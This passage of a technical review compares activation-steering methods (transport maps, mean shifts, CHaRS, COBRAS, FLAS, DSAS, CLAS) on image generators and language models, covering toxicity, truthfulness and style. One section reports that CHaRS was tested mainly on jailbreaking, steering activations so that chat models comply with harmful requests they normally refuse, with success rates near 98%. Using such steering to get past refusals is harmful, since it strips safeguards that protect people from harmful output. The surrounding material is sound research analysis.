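Maiorca and colleagues expect the maps to work best for properties of the whole image, because the same map acts at every position. Suppose a channel has the value 10 wherever there is an elephant and 0 elsewhere, and the elephant fills a tenth of the picture. The channel's average is 1 with the elephant and 0 without it. A mean shift subtracts 1 everywhere, so the elephant's positions go from 10 to 9 and the background goes from 0 to −1. This brings the average to 0 but leaves the elephant in the picture. A watercolour texture doesn't have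 this problem, because it changes the channel by a similar amount across the picture.

The transport support, which AcT uses by default when removing a concept, can worsen this problem. If the source averages lie between 0.5 and 2, both the 10s and the 0s fall outside the support, so the map leaves them unchanged. Linear-AcT still removed elephants on SDXL, perhaps because it acts mostly on less local signals, such as the effects of the word "elephant" across the whole grid before the picture has taken shape.

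The other limit comes from denoising in several steps. The network receives almost pure noise at the start and a nearly finished picture at the end, so its activations change between steps. Suppose that a channel averages 0 on source prompts and 2 on target prompts in the first step, and 10 on both in the last. A mean shift fitted in the first step adds 2 at every step, so it raises the last average to 12 when it should stay at 10. An affine map could handle both steps, since 0.8a + 2 sends 0 to 2 and leaves 10 unchanged. But an affine map that fits two steps will rarely fit four, and some generators use 28 or more.

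Maiorca and colleagues therefore recommend these maps only for one-step generators. This is more cautious than the earlier evidence requires, because Linear-AcT did well on SDXL and FLUX with four steps. For longer sequences, they suggest giving the hypernetwork the step number as an extra input, so that it can predict different maps for each step.

### SHIFT and SteeringDiffusion

Two other methods steer generators with many denoising steps, but neither estimates a transport map. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) adds a constant vector at every step. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) learns a scaling and a shift and applies them mainly in the late steps.

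| | SHIFT | SteeringDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | two versions of FLUX | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL |
| What it changes | text tokens | features of the picture |
| How it finds the change | difference of means over 20 to 135 prompt pairs | gradient descent on about 250 images of a style |
| When it acts | every step | mainly late steps |
| Main use | removing concepts | adding styles |

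SHIFT acts on the text stream of FLUX's two-stream blocks. Konovalova and colleagues run pairs of prompts, one with a concept and one without, using the same random noise for both, and record the text tokens after each block in the first denoising step. For every token position, they average the differences across pairs and scale the result to length 1. To remove the concept, they subtract this vector multiplied by a strength α.

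SHIFT steers the output of a block rather than the update computed inside it. A block adds an update R to its input X. Suppose the output on one prompt is X⁻ + R⁻ and we want X⁺ + R⁺. Correcting only the update gives X⁻ + R⁺, which still lacks X⁺ − X⁻, while correcting the sum gives exactly the output we want. This argument holds for a single block. If every block added its full difference, the later ones would overshoot, as with simultaneous fitting in AcT. The steering strength needs tuning anyway, because SHIFT scales its vectors to length 1, which discards the size of the difference.

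The strength also depends on the prompt and on the current activations:

α = γ · η · c.

Here γ is a constant chosen by the user, and c is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept, with negative values set to 0 and high values capped. η comes from a linear classifier that estimates the probability p that the concept is present in the activations. Up to a cap, η is approximately p/(1 − p), so it is about 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.1. SHIFT therefore has little effect on prompts and activations unrelated to the concept.

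Konovalova and colleagues used FLUX.1 [schnell], the four-step version, to generate images for 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content. A detector found 612 exposed body parts without steering, 105 with SHIFT, and 342 with the best of the methods that change the model's weights. SHIFT hardly changed CLIP similarity on ordinary captions (from 31.59 to 31.50 out of 100).

SHIFT's advantage was much smaller on FLUX.1 [dev], which uses 28 steps. SHIFT reduced the count from 605 to 152, and a method that edits the weights with a closed-form formula reduced it to 173. Vectors computed on the four-step model worked almost as well as those computed on FLUX.1 [dev] itself and reduced the count to 156.

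SHIFT was less effective at removing small objects. At the highest strength tested, it reduced the share of people with glasses from 93.2% to 52.2% and the share with hats from 90.0% to 47.8%. The pictures also changed considerably in other ways. Konovalova and colleagues say that SHIFT redirects the image as a whole and isn't meant for editing one part of it. The difficulty with local changes is therefore not specific to affine maps.

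SteeringDiffusion is closer to HyperTransport, because a small network produces its scalings and shifts. It turns the prompt into a short code v, usually of 16 numbers, and computes a scaling γ(v) and a shift β(v) for each steered block. It then adds

Δ = s · f(t) · (γ(v) ⊙ h̃ + β(v))

to the block's features, where h̃ is the normalised activation vector and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The factor f(t) is near 0 in the early denoising steps and rises towards 1 in the late ones, and the user sets the strength s. Wu and Summa train the network with the usual denoising loss on images in the desired style. There are no source and target activations to match, so s = 1 doesn't correspond to a full transport, and they use values up to 2.

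On four styles, raising s always strengthened the style and reduced similarity to the unsteered image. SteeringDiffusion also compares its method with a LoRA of about the same size, for art nouveau on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At roughly equal similarity to the unsteered image, its method moved the images 33%, 41% and 80% further towards the style than LoRA did at three strengths. The 80% figure slightly overstates the advantage, because the SteeringDiffusion images were less similar to the originals (0.867 against 0.877 for LoRA). Raising LoRA beyond its normal strength lowered its style score. All of these results are CLIP measurements, which can miss a lot, as the LinEAS user study showed, and SteeringDiffusion did not include a human study.

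The two results seem to conflict on whether steering must vary between denoising steps. Konovalova and colleagues report that one vector from the first step works as well as a separate vector for each step. Wu and Summa found that without f(t), high strengths damaged the content and the control became less regular. But SHIFT steers text tokens, which start from the same prompt at every step, so their activations probably change less than those of the picture. The tasks also differ. Early steps mostly determine the layout and late steps the texture, so a method that adds a style can act later, while one that removes an object probably has to act early. These results don't show whether a single affine map on image activations would work over 28 steps.

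### Language models that fill in masks

Some language models also generate by denoising. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, predicts a token for every blank at once, keeps some of those tokens and predicts the rest again. Kept tokens are final, so each step requires choosing which tokens to keep and how many.

Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) study this decision on LLaDA-8B, a model of this kind, in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*. They steer layers 9 to 24 with diagonal AcT, which applies a separate affine map to each activation, and compare it with a mean shift and with no steering. The targets include the sentiment and subjectivity of texts generated from 300 Amazon prompts.

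Normally, the model keeps the prediction it is most confident about. Aigueperse and colleagues also measure how much each predicted token contributes to the target, by deleting it and checking how far a sentiment score, for example, falls. They then rank the predictions by

r = wq + (1 − w)d,

where q is the model's confidence, d is the token's contribution rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w sets the balance. At w = 1, this is the usual rule. Suppose that one token has q = 0.9 and d = 0.1, and another has q = 0.7 and d = 0.9. The model keeps the first at w = 1, but at w = 0.75 their scores are 0.70 and 0.75, so it keeps the second.

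As w decreased, the target score and the perplexity both rose, whether the model was steered with AcT, steered with the mean shift or not steered at all. Choosing which tokens to keep therefore gives further control beyond activation steering, with the usual loss of fluency. Aigueperse and colleagues saw the same pattern on Dream-7B, a masked diffusion model built from an ordinary language model.

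The experiment mainly shows that AcT's maps can run inside a diffusion language model. Aigueperse and colleagues tested each steering method at only one strength and didn't tune its settings, so the results don't show whether AcT works better than a mean shift. They mention concurrent work by Lek and colleagues (2026) that fits affine transport maps specifically for masked diffusion models. They also cite a 2025 study by Shnaidman and colleagues in which steering had the most effect in the early denoising steps. That makes sense for a model that can't change a token once it has kept it, whereas late steering worked for picture styles.

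## Transport maps that treat activations jointly

The maps described so far change each activation on its own, so they can give every activation the right distribution and still produce the wrong combinations of values. Suppose two activations, x and y, have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both the source set and the target set. Their correlation is 0.8 in the source set, so they tend to be high together, but −0.8 in the target set, so one tends to be high when the other is low. Separate maps leave both activations unchanged, so a source input at x = y = 2 stays there. Along the diagonal x = y, that point is about two standard deviations from the source mean but more than six from the target mean.

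### Matching means and covariances

The optimal map between Gaussian vectors, T(v) = m₂ + A(v − m₁), corrects this. Here m₁ and m₂ are again the source and target means, and A is the only symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that turns the source covariances into those of the target, AΣ₁A = Σ₂. In the example, this gives

T(x, y) = ( (5x − 4y)/3, (5y − 4x)/3 ).

The map shrinks the activations by a factor of 3 along the diagonal where the two are equal, and stretches them by the same factor along the diagonal where they have opposite signs. It moves the point (2, 2) to about (0.67, 0.67), a typical distance from the target set's mean.

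Treating activations jointly requires a much larger map. For the 52 normalisation layers of Gemma2-2B, the matrices would hold 276 million numbers, about a tenth of the number of weights in the model. The covariances are also hard to estimate. Even with 23,040 examples, ten for every activation in a layer, the estimated variances would range from about 0.47 to 1.73 across directions if the true variance were 1 in every direction. The mean is much easier to estimate, because the error in each of its coordinates doesn't grow with the number of activations.

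If only the means have to match, the covariances don't matter. *Representation Surgery* (Singh and colleagues, 2024) considers affine maps T(v) = Wv + b that give the source activations the target's mean, and shows that the one that moves them least is a mean shift. To see why, write ṽ for v − m₁. A map that gets the mean right moves v by (m₂ − m₁) + (W − I)ṽ, and the average squared length of this movement is

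‖m₂ − m₁‖² + E‖(W − I)ṽ‖².

The second term can't be negative, and it is zero when W = I. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* notes that the same least-squares problem leads to the map with A if the covariances must also match. Neither result shows that matching the covariances steers a model better.

In one large comparison, matching covariances did worse than adding a mean shift. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, tested several methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The methods included CAA, which adds a mean shift, and MiMiC, the covariance-matching method from *Representation Surgery*. They scored TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, and MiMiC scored 5 to 22 points lower than CAA, depending on the model. MiMiC also left more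 toxicity than CAA on all four models, about as much as Linear-AcT did. But the methods didn't steer equally strongly. On Falcon-7B, CAA had the lowest toxicity of any method, but the perplexity of its text rose from 15 to 76.

Covariances seem to help more with editing facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also infer that the tower is in Italy. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents a fact as a distribution of prompts, made up of paraphrases and logical implications. It then uses a linear transport map to move the activations for the old fact to those for the new one, matching both mean and covariance.

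*SAKE* compares this map with a plain mean shift on three scores. Two measure whether the model combines the new fact correctly with other facts, and the third measures whether it still applies the fact when a question uses another name for its subject. On Llama 2-7B, the transport map scored 44.3%, 27.6% and 53.3%, while the mean shift scored 20.8%, 20.6% and 50.2%. On GPT2-XL, the gains were only 1 to 2 points. The mean shift had no adjustable strength, and adding and tuning one might have closed part of the gap on Llama 2-7B.

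### Several shifts instead of one

CHaRS, the method proposed in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, avoids large covariance matrices by dividing the activations into clusters. Toxic comments include insults, threats and slurs, for example, and these may occupy different regions of the activation space. CHaRS gives each region its own shift:

1. Divide the source activation vectors into K clusters with k-means, which groups vectors around K centres, and do the same for the target vectors.
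2. Compute the squared distance C_ij between each source centre a_i and each target centre b_j.
3. Find a transport plan P, where P_ij is the share of all activations that goes from source cluster i to target cluster j.
4. For a new activation vector v, add a weighted average of the shifts b_j − a_i. A shift gets more weight if P_ij is large and if v is close to a_i.

The plan minimises

Σ_ij P_ij C_ij + ε Σ_ij P_ij log P_ij.

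Each source cluster must send out exactly its share of the activations, and each target cluster must receive exactly its share. The first sum is the usual transport cost. The second, weighted by ε, favors plans that spread each source cluster over several targets, so a small ε pairs each source with few targets and a large ε spreads it over many. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this "entropic" version quickly. It starts from exp(−C_ij/ε) and rescales the rows and columns in turn until their sums match the required shares.

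Suppose that 75% of the source values lie around 0 and 25% around 10, while 75% of the target values lie around 2 and 25% around 6. The means are 2.5 and 3, so a mean shift adds 0.5 to every value, which moves the clusters to 0.5 and 10.5 rather than 2 and 6. A sharp transport plan sends 0 to 2 and 10 to 6, shifting the first cluster by +2 and the second by −4.

CHaRS doesn't change the spread within a cluster, because estimates of the covariances would be too noisy. Giving each cluster a separate variance for every activation brought no improvement in the CHaRS experiments.

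The main test of CHaRS was jailbreaking, or getting a chat model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. On seven models, CHaRS raised the success rate by 1 to 7 points over activation addition with a mean shift, for example from 91.35% to 98.08% on Gemma2-9B. But there were only 104 test requests, so the gain was between one and seven requests per model. CHaRS also had an extra setting to tune, the number of clusters K. The success rate rose and fell unpredictably as K changed, and the rate in the main results for Qwen2.5-3B is the highest in the published sweep over K. The researchers therefore seem to have chosen K using the test requests.

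Optimal transport added little when each variant used its best number of clusters. On Qwen2.5-7B, pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbour reached 94.23%, one request fewer than the transport plan's 95.19%. The gap was much larger when both used five clusters, where nearest-neighbour pairing reached 76.92%, but that comparison favours the transport plan, which did best with five.

For toxicity, the group compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT but not with a mean shift. CHaRS reduced toxicity more on all three models, for example to 1.03% rather than 1.80% on Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.25 to 0.53 more than Linear-AcT did and lowered MMLU by 0.2 to 1.1 points more, so its lower toxicity may be partly due to stronger steering. When 44 participants compared the style of images from FLUX.1 [dev], they preferred CHaRS to Linear-AcT in 54% of comparisons for cyberpunk and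 79% for sketch.

### How much the clusters add

Makarov tested whether CHaRS steers any differently from a mean shift. In the example with two clusters, the average of the two shifts, weighted by cluster size, is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5, the same as the mean shift. A completely blurred plan would send both clusters to the overall target mean, 3, so the shifts would be +3 and −7. Their weighted average is also 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 7 = 0.5. Makarov proves that the weighted average equals the mean shift for every transport plan. Each target cluster receives exactly its share, so the weighted average of the destinations is always the target mean.

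The clusters therefore matter only if the weights depend strongly on the input. A value of 5 is equally far from both source centres, so its weights are the cluster sizes and it receives the mean shift. In the published CHaRS code for toxicity, almost every token is likewise roughly equally far from all of the centres, because the code clusters the averages of whole texts, which lie close together, but applies the map to single tokens, which lie far from them. For a typical token, the average push differed from the mean shift by only 0.7% to 2.7%.

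To compare CHaRS with Mean-AcT on text, Makarov fitted maps on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and had Gemma2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B continue 3,000 toxic prompts, using the code's default settings at every layer. Before the run, Makarov decided to count the two methods as equivalent if their toxicity differed by less than 10% and their perplexity by less than 2%, with confidence intervals entirely inside these limits. The methods were equivalent in all eight tests, which covered both models, two steering strengths and both measures.

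The study doesn't cover jailbreaking, for which CHaRS had its most extensive results. But Makarov points to a later paper, *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026), whose method adapts each shift by comparing the activation with the source and target examples. In that paper, CHaRS was only about one point ahead of activation addition. The paper has the same first author as the CHaRS paper, so the small lead is unlikely to reflect a bias against CHaRS.

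Makarov then built a "selective" version that can differ from a mean shift. It clusters tokens instead of texts, uses 32 clusters, pairs them sharply and gives much more weight to the nearest clusters. At strength 3, three times the full shift at a single layer, it left 39% less toxicity than a mean shift on Gemma and 61% less on Granite. A mean shift could match these toxicity levels at strengths of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite, but the selective map's perplexity was then 7.2% and 12.5% lower, respectively.

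This is one of the few comparisons that test a mean shift at several strengths, and the selective map still did better. However, the gain appears only with strong steering, and toxicity did not differ significantly at strength 1. The advantage also held under two other toxicity classifiers on Granite, but under only one of them on Gemma. The settings came partly from pilot runs on the same prompts.

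Some of the gain may come from a better single direction rather than from the clusters. A nearly constant shift, built from the same clusters and plan, left about 30% less toxicity than the mean shift on both models at strength 3. Makarov concludes that the CHaRS defaults amount to one vector, but leaves open whether several vectors help under other settings. A blurred plan is clearly harmful when the weights are selective. With the ε from the CHaRS code, the selective map reduced the text to repeated fragments at strength 3.

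Makarov tested steering on quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits to save memory, using an 8-bit format (INT8) and a 4-bit format (NF4). Refitting a clustered map on the NF4 model changed its average shift by 11% to 13%, about as much as it changed the mean shift. At strength 3, the selective map removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity in both formats and still outperformed the mean shift. Refitting was probably unnecessary, because maps from the full-precision model added no significant toxicity on NF4. The confidence intervals rule out an increase larger than 14% of the toxicity that remains after the mean shift.

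### Giving some examples more weight

*Steering by Influence* keeps the separate affine maps of Linear-AcT and LinEAS but weights examples by their influence rather than equally. An example's influence is an estimate of how much a little extra training on it would make the model prefer completions that express the concept to completions that don't. The method computes an influence for each layer from gradients and an approximation of the curvature of the loss, then uses a softmax to turn the influences into weights that add up to 1. The weights apply to the source examples when removing a concept and to the target examples when inducing one.

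With unequal weights, matching by rank has to split some examples. Suppose the source values 1 and 2 have equal weights, and the target values 4 and 8 have weights 0.75 and 0.25. Then 1 goes to 4, and 2 is split equally between 4 and 8, so its average destination is 6. The fitted map is T(a) = 2a + 2, whereas equal target weights would have given T(a) = 4a. All activations in a layer share the same example weights, but each still has its own map, so the method can't correct the correlation in the example at the start of this section.

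On Gemma2-2B, adding influence weighting to LinEAS reduced the share of continuations that a language model judged toxic from 9.5% to 1.8% on held-out Jigsaw prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 52.0%, and perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 32.4 to 34.6. The maps were also fitted to examples from Jigsaw. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share fell only from 4.1% to 3.4%, and toxicity measured by a separate classifier rose slightly.

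The weighted version of Linear-AcT was less useful. It reduced toxicity on the Jigsaw prompts from 25.7% to 17.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, but MMLU fell from 51.7% to 27.6%, close to chance. In concept induction on Gemma2-2B, it raised the concept score only from 0.708 to 0.721, while perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 91 to about 1,010.

These experiments did not test a mean shift. Weighting the examples also changes their mean, so testing a weighted mean shift would be a simple way to find out whether the gain depends on the affine maps at all.

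### Moving activations along a path

Other methods move an activation in several small steps and choose a new direction at each one. The direction comes from a velocity field, a function that gives a direction and speed for every point. For example, if the velocity is 4 − a, where a is the current activation value, two steps of length 0.5 move a value of 0 to 2 and then to 3, while a value of 4 does not change. If the velocity is constant, the procedure shifts every activation by the same amount.

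COBRAS, the method of Dalili and colleagues, moves activation vectors over the surface of a sphere. They chose a sphere because the vectors at a given layer have similar lengths, with a standard deviation of 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean, depending on the model. A straight path would change the length along the way. For example, the straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71. COBRAS restores the vector's original length at the end.

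Its inputs are activations from desired and undesired examples, taken at the last token. To connect them, COBRAS uses a Schrödinger bridge. Imagine points that diffuse randomly over the sphere. The bridge is the random motion closest to this diffusion that starts from the undesired distribution and ends at the desired one. For two finite sets of examples, it reduces to a table of probabilities P_ji for pairing undesired example j with desired example i. COBRAS starts from reference probabilities

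Q_ji ∝ exp(−d_ji²/2ε),

where d_ji is the distance along the sphere, and finds the closest table in which all examples within a set have the same total weight. This is another entropic transport problem, so Sinkhorn's algorithm solves it and there is no network to train. While the model generates text, COBRAS moves each activation towards desired examples and away from undesired ones, giving more weight to those nearby. It also adapts its strength to the input.

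| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | Mean shift | COBRAS | Toxicity, unsteered | Mean shift | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.0% | 61.0% | 68.1% | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 67.7% | 69.7% | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.114 |

The mean shift here is CAA, and the TruthfulQA score is again truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. On that score, COBRAS was ahead by 7 points on Llama3.1-8B and by 2 to 3 on the other models, where runs varied by about 1 to 2 points. It also made answers less informative. On Mistral-7B, 80.3% of answers were informative with COBRAS, compared with 88.2% with CAA and 94.8% without steering. For toxicity, COBRAS had a clear advantage on Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B but a negligible one on Qwen2.5-7B. CAA's extreme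 perplexity on Falcon-7B suggests that its steering strength was far from ideal there, so better tuning might narrow some of these gaps.

The main practical weakness of COBRAS is that it has to compare each activation with the stored examples at every step. Fitting also takes a lot of computation for large sets, because the table has an entry for every pair. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation doesn't prove that the practical steering rule is optimal.

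FLAS (flow-based activation steering) learns its velocity field from text. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a small transformer that takes in the activations at one layer, the current time t and a written description c of the concept. They then update the activations h in N steps:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c).

The total time T controls the steering strength, and the default is three steps. The velocity can differ between tokens because the network processes the whole text so far. Jin and colleagues train the network on examples of about 16,000 concepts with the ordinary next-token loss, so that the steered model learns to write the desired text. A small penalty discourages the network from moving activations in the same direction for different concepts. FLAS never compares the activations with a target distribution, so it is a transport method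 only in the loose sense that it moves activations, and no value of T corresponds to full transport.

The experiments use AxBench, in which a judge model scores each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The scores below are for concepts in the training set. HyperSteer, an earlier method, uses a network to predict a single steering vector from a description.

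| Method | Gemma-2-2B-IT | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| AcT, layer 20 | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| AcT, all layers | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

FLAS scores far higher than the mean shift. Poor tuning of the mean shift is unlikely to explain the difference, since AxBench selects the strength of such methods separately for each concept on a development set, while FLAS used T = 2 for every concept. On new concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger one.

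FLAS keeps most of this gain when it takes a single step instead of following a path. With the smaller model, it scored 0.837 on new concepts with one step and 1.015 with three, and ten steps were no better than three. The paths do bend, as the early steps at T = 2 point in quite different directions from the later ones. But FLAS's large advantage over the mean shift seems to come mainly from training a powerful network on the text it should produce.

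That training is also the main weakness of FLAS. The network has 97.6 million parameters for the 2-billion-parameter model and 255 million for the larger one, and every new base model needs its own network. The network also needs thousands of training concepts to generalise well, whereas a mean shift needs only a few hundred sentences about one concept. All the results come from AxBench and its automatic judge, so they don't show whether FLAS would reduce toxicity or make answers more truthful.

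## Deciding which inputs to steer, and how strongly

Mean-AcT, Linear-AcT and LinEAS apply the same maps to every input, including those that need no correction. They raise perplexity and lower MMLU scores partly because they also steer the model on encyclopedia sentences and exam questions, which contain almost nothing toxic.

The damage can be much worse when the target set is narrow. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content and fitted a mean shift from sentences about bananas to refusals. With the shift applied at full strength, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a remark about creating an instance of a "User" class. Their method, Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), first appeared in December 2025. It keeps the existing maps and adds a classifier at each layer that sets the steering strength for each token.

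### A classifier at each layer

Let t be the vector of a token's activations at layer ℓ. The classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a number between 0 and 1:

h_ℓ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_ℓ·t − b_ℓ)).

This number estimates the probability that the token comes from the source set. DSAS uses it to mix the original vector with the steered one:

T_DSAS(t) = (1 − h_ℓ(t)) t + h_ℓ(t) T_ℓ(t; λ).

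Here T_ℓ(t; λ) is any steering map at the fixed strength λ. For the maps in this report that interpolate with λ, the effective strength is λh. At λ = 1, a token with h = 0.9 moves nine tenths of the way to its destination, and one with h = 0.05 moves a twentieth.

Training the classifier requires a third set of examples, the control set, made up of inputs that steering should leave unchanged. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic sentences as the source set, 32 non-toxic ones as the target set and another 32 non-toxic ones as the control set. The classifier learns to separate source from control, while the target set is used only to fit the map. The target and control sets differ more in the banana experiment, where the targets are refusals and the controls are ordinary sentences about cats, books or music. A classifier trained to separate text about bananas from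 refusals might learn only to recognise refusals, and it would then flag nearly all ordinary text for steering.

Nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, so the classifier trains on activations averaged over each sentence. To limit overfitting, the researchers first reduce these averages to the five directions in which they vary most. They can also skip layers where the classifier does badly on held-out examples. In the banana experiment, they steered only layers where the classifier's accuracy was above 75%, but for toxicity they steered every chosen layer.

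DSAS works best with λ above 1, even for maps where λ = 1 should mean full transport. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to averaging. The map covers the distance between average toxic and average non-toxic sentences, but individual toxic tokens lie further from non-toxic ones. On Gemma2-2B, they measured the token distance as 2.84 times the sentence distance. That figure is probably too high, because they picked the tokens by their classifier scores, and the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens would lie far apart even if the scores had nothing to do with toxicity. A simpler reason for a larger λ is that h is always below 1.

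### Training the classifier with the maps

DSAS can be added to finished LinEAS maps, or the classifier and the maps can train together. Joint training needs a change to the loss. Nothing in the LinEAS loss favours a low strength, so training on it alone pushes the strength towards 1 for every token, which is ordinary LinEAS again. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing the control sentences:

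R = Σ_ℓ (1/n) Σᵢ ‖â_ℓi − a_ℓi‖²,

where a_ℓi is the average activation vector of control sentence i in the unsteered model, and â_ℓi is the same average with steering on. The new loss is C + γR, where C is the LinEAS loss. No sorting is necessary for R, because every control sentence has its own unsteered version to compare with. The penalty also fills a gap in LinEAS, whose loss ignores what the maps do to harmless text.

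The weight γ doesn't need precise tuning. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, toxicity stayed between 12.2% and 12.5% for every γ tested from 0.1 to 2. At γ = 50, toxicity was 23.1%, close to the unsteered 25.5%, and the MMLU score matched its unsteered value. The researchers used γ = 1. They also tried replacing the logistic function with a ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so that the learned strength can exceed 1.

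### Toxicity with and without dynamic scaling

The main comparison extends the earlier one between CAA and LinEAS, with the same TET prompts and the same limits on how far steering may raise perplexity or lower MMLU. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also included three older methods that adapt to the input:

- CAST checks whether the prompt's activations resemble a stored direction. If they do, it steers the whole answer at a fixed strength.
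- MERA uses a classifier too, and makes the smallest shift that brings the estimated probability of unwanted content down to a chosen limit.
- AlphaSteer learns a matrix that computes a shift from the activations, with the constraint that the shift must be close to zero for harmless inputs.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
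| CAST | 11.46% | 14.07% | 11.13% |
| MERA | 13.23% | 4.61% | 15.28% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42% | 6.89% | 16.32% |
| CAA | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
| ITI | 16.50% | 6.97% | 18.76% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79% | 3.17% | 13.84% |
| LinEAS | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |
| LinEAS and DSAS trained jointly (ReLU) | 5.18% | 1.64% | 12.89% |
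| LinEAS and DSAS trained jointly (logistic) | 6.11% | 0.91% | 14.83% |

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine pairings of model and steering method, by 18% to 65%. MMLU scores with and without it differed by at most 0.7 points. Because DSAS leaves harmless text mostly alone, it allows a higher λ, which lowers toxicity at about the same utility. Joint training helped on Gemma2-2B but not on the two Qwen models.

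Adapting to the input does not guarantee better results. Plain CAA, which does not adapt, left less toxicity than MERA and AlphaSteer on two of the three models. AlphaSteer was at a disadvantage with so few examples, since its matrix has about 5.3 million entries per layer on Gemma2-2B, compared with 2,305 parameters for a DSAS classifier. CAST did badly on Gemma2-2B because its trigger rarely fired. But on Qwen2.5-7B it left less toxicity than every version of DSAS except the one with CAA, and it scored 1.3 points higher than that version on MMLU. Deciding once per prompt whether to steer can therefore be competitive when the trigger is good.

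The test is also fairly easy for a classifier, because Wikipedia sentences and exam questions rarely resemble abusive comments. Harmless text that sounds harmful, such as a news report about hate speech, would be harder to classify correctly.

An outside group, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), found little benefit from DSAS in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. They tested it on 11 tasks, with four models and three ways of finding a steering direction. Average accuracy with DSAS ranged from 4.7 points lower than with a fixed steering strength to 2.6 points higher. But steering was supposed to change the response to every test prompt, so the test couldn't show any benefit from leaving other prompts alone. The results are a reason not to expect DSAS to make steering itself more effective.

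### Blurring a banana

A single map for the whole grid handles objects in images poorly, and a strength that varies by position could help. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested this on the one-step generator DMD2 by trying to blur a picture only if it contained a chosen object. For each of six objects, including bananas, castles and elephants, they fitted CAA on 32 prompts and blurred versions of those prompts, with 32 unrelated prompts as the control set.

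CAA alone blurred all pictures about equally. With DSAS, it blurred mainly the pictures with the object and left the others much closer to their unsteered versions. Within a picture, though, the blur usually spread beyond the object, because the steering strength was highest over the banana but also clearly raised elsewhere.

This may be because the classifier is trained only on averages over the whole grid, with nothing to mark where the banana is. The classifier does somewhat better on text, despite the same limitation. In comments where people had marked the toxic words, a marked token scored higher than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, against 50% by chance.

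### Learning the strength from example texts

Hsu and colleagues give two reasons for their disappointing DSAS results. One λ has to serve all layers, although activations differ in size between them, and the classifier learns to detect a property instead of learning which strength works. Their own method, contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), learns the strength directly. At each layer it adds a fixed direction d to the activations h, multiplied by a strength that depends on h:

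h + (w·h + b) d.

CLAS learns the gate's parameters, w and b, from 10 example texts per task, using the ordinary next-token loss. The gate's output can be negative or greater than 1. On Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS averaged 86.5% accuracy over the 11 tasks, compared with 65.1% for steering at a fixed strength.

The gate may do more than choose how strongly to steer. Multiplying out the formula gives (I + dwᵀ)h + bd, so the gate adds a trained rank-one matrix to the layer, much as LoRA does to a weight matrix. Even with a random d, CLAS scored 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, more than the proper direction at a fixed strength. On the other three models, gated random directions did worse than the proper direction at a fixed strength, but far better than random directions without a gate.

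In October 2026, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, used such gates to steer towards a language and a behaviour at the same time, for example humorous answers in Polish. Each property has its own direction, a difference of means, and its own gate, and the model adds both shifts at every layer:

h + (w₁·h + b₁) d₁ + (w₂·h + b₂) d₂.

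When two separately trained gates are combined, each receives activations unlike those it was trained on, because the other gate's shift has already changed them at earlier layers. The team therefore starts from the separate gates and trains them further together, on texts with both properties. It tested nine models on 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour. The score combines success on each property with the relevance of the answer, and is low if any of the three is low.

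| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strength | 49.6% |
| Separately trained gates | 64.8% |
| Prompting | 72.4% |
| Second gate trained with the first one frozen | 78.3% |
| Jointly trained gates | 82.5% |

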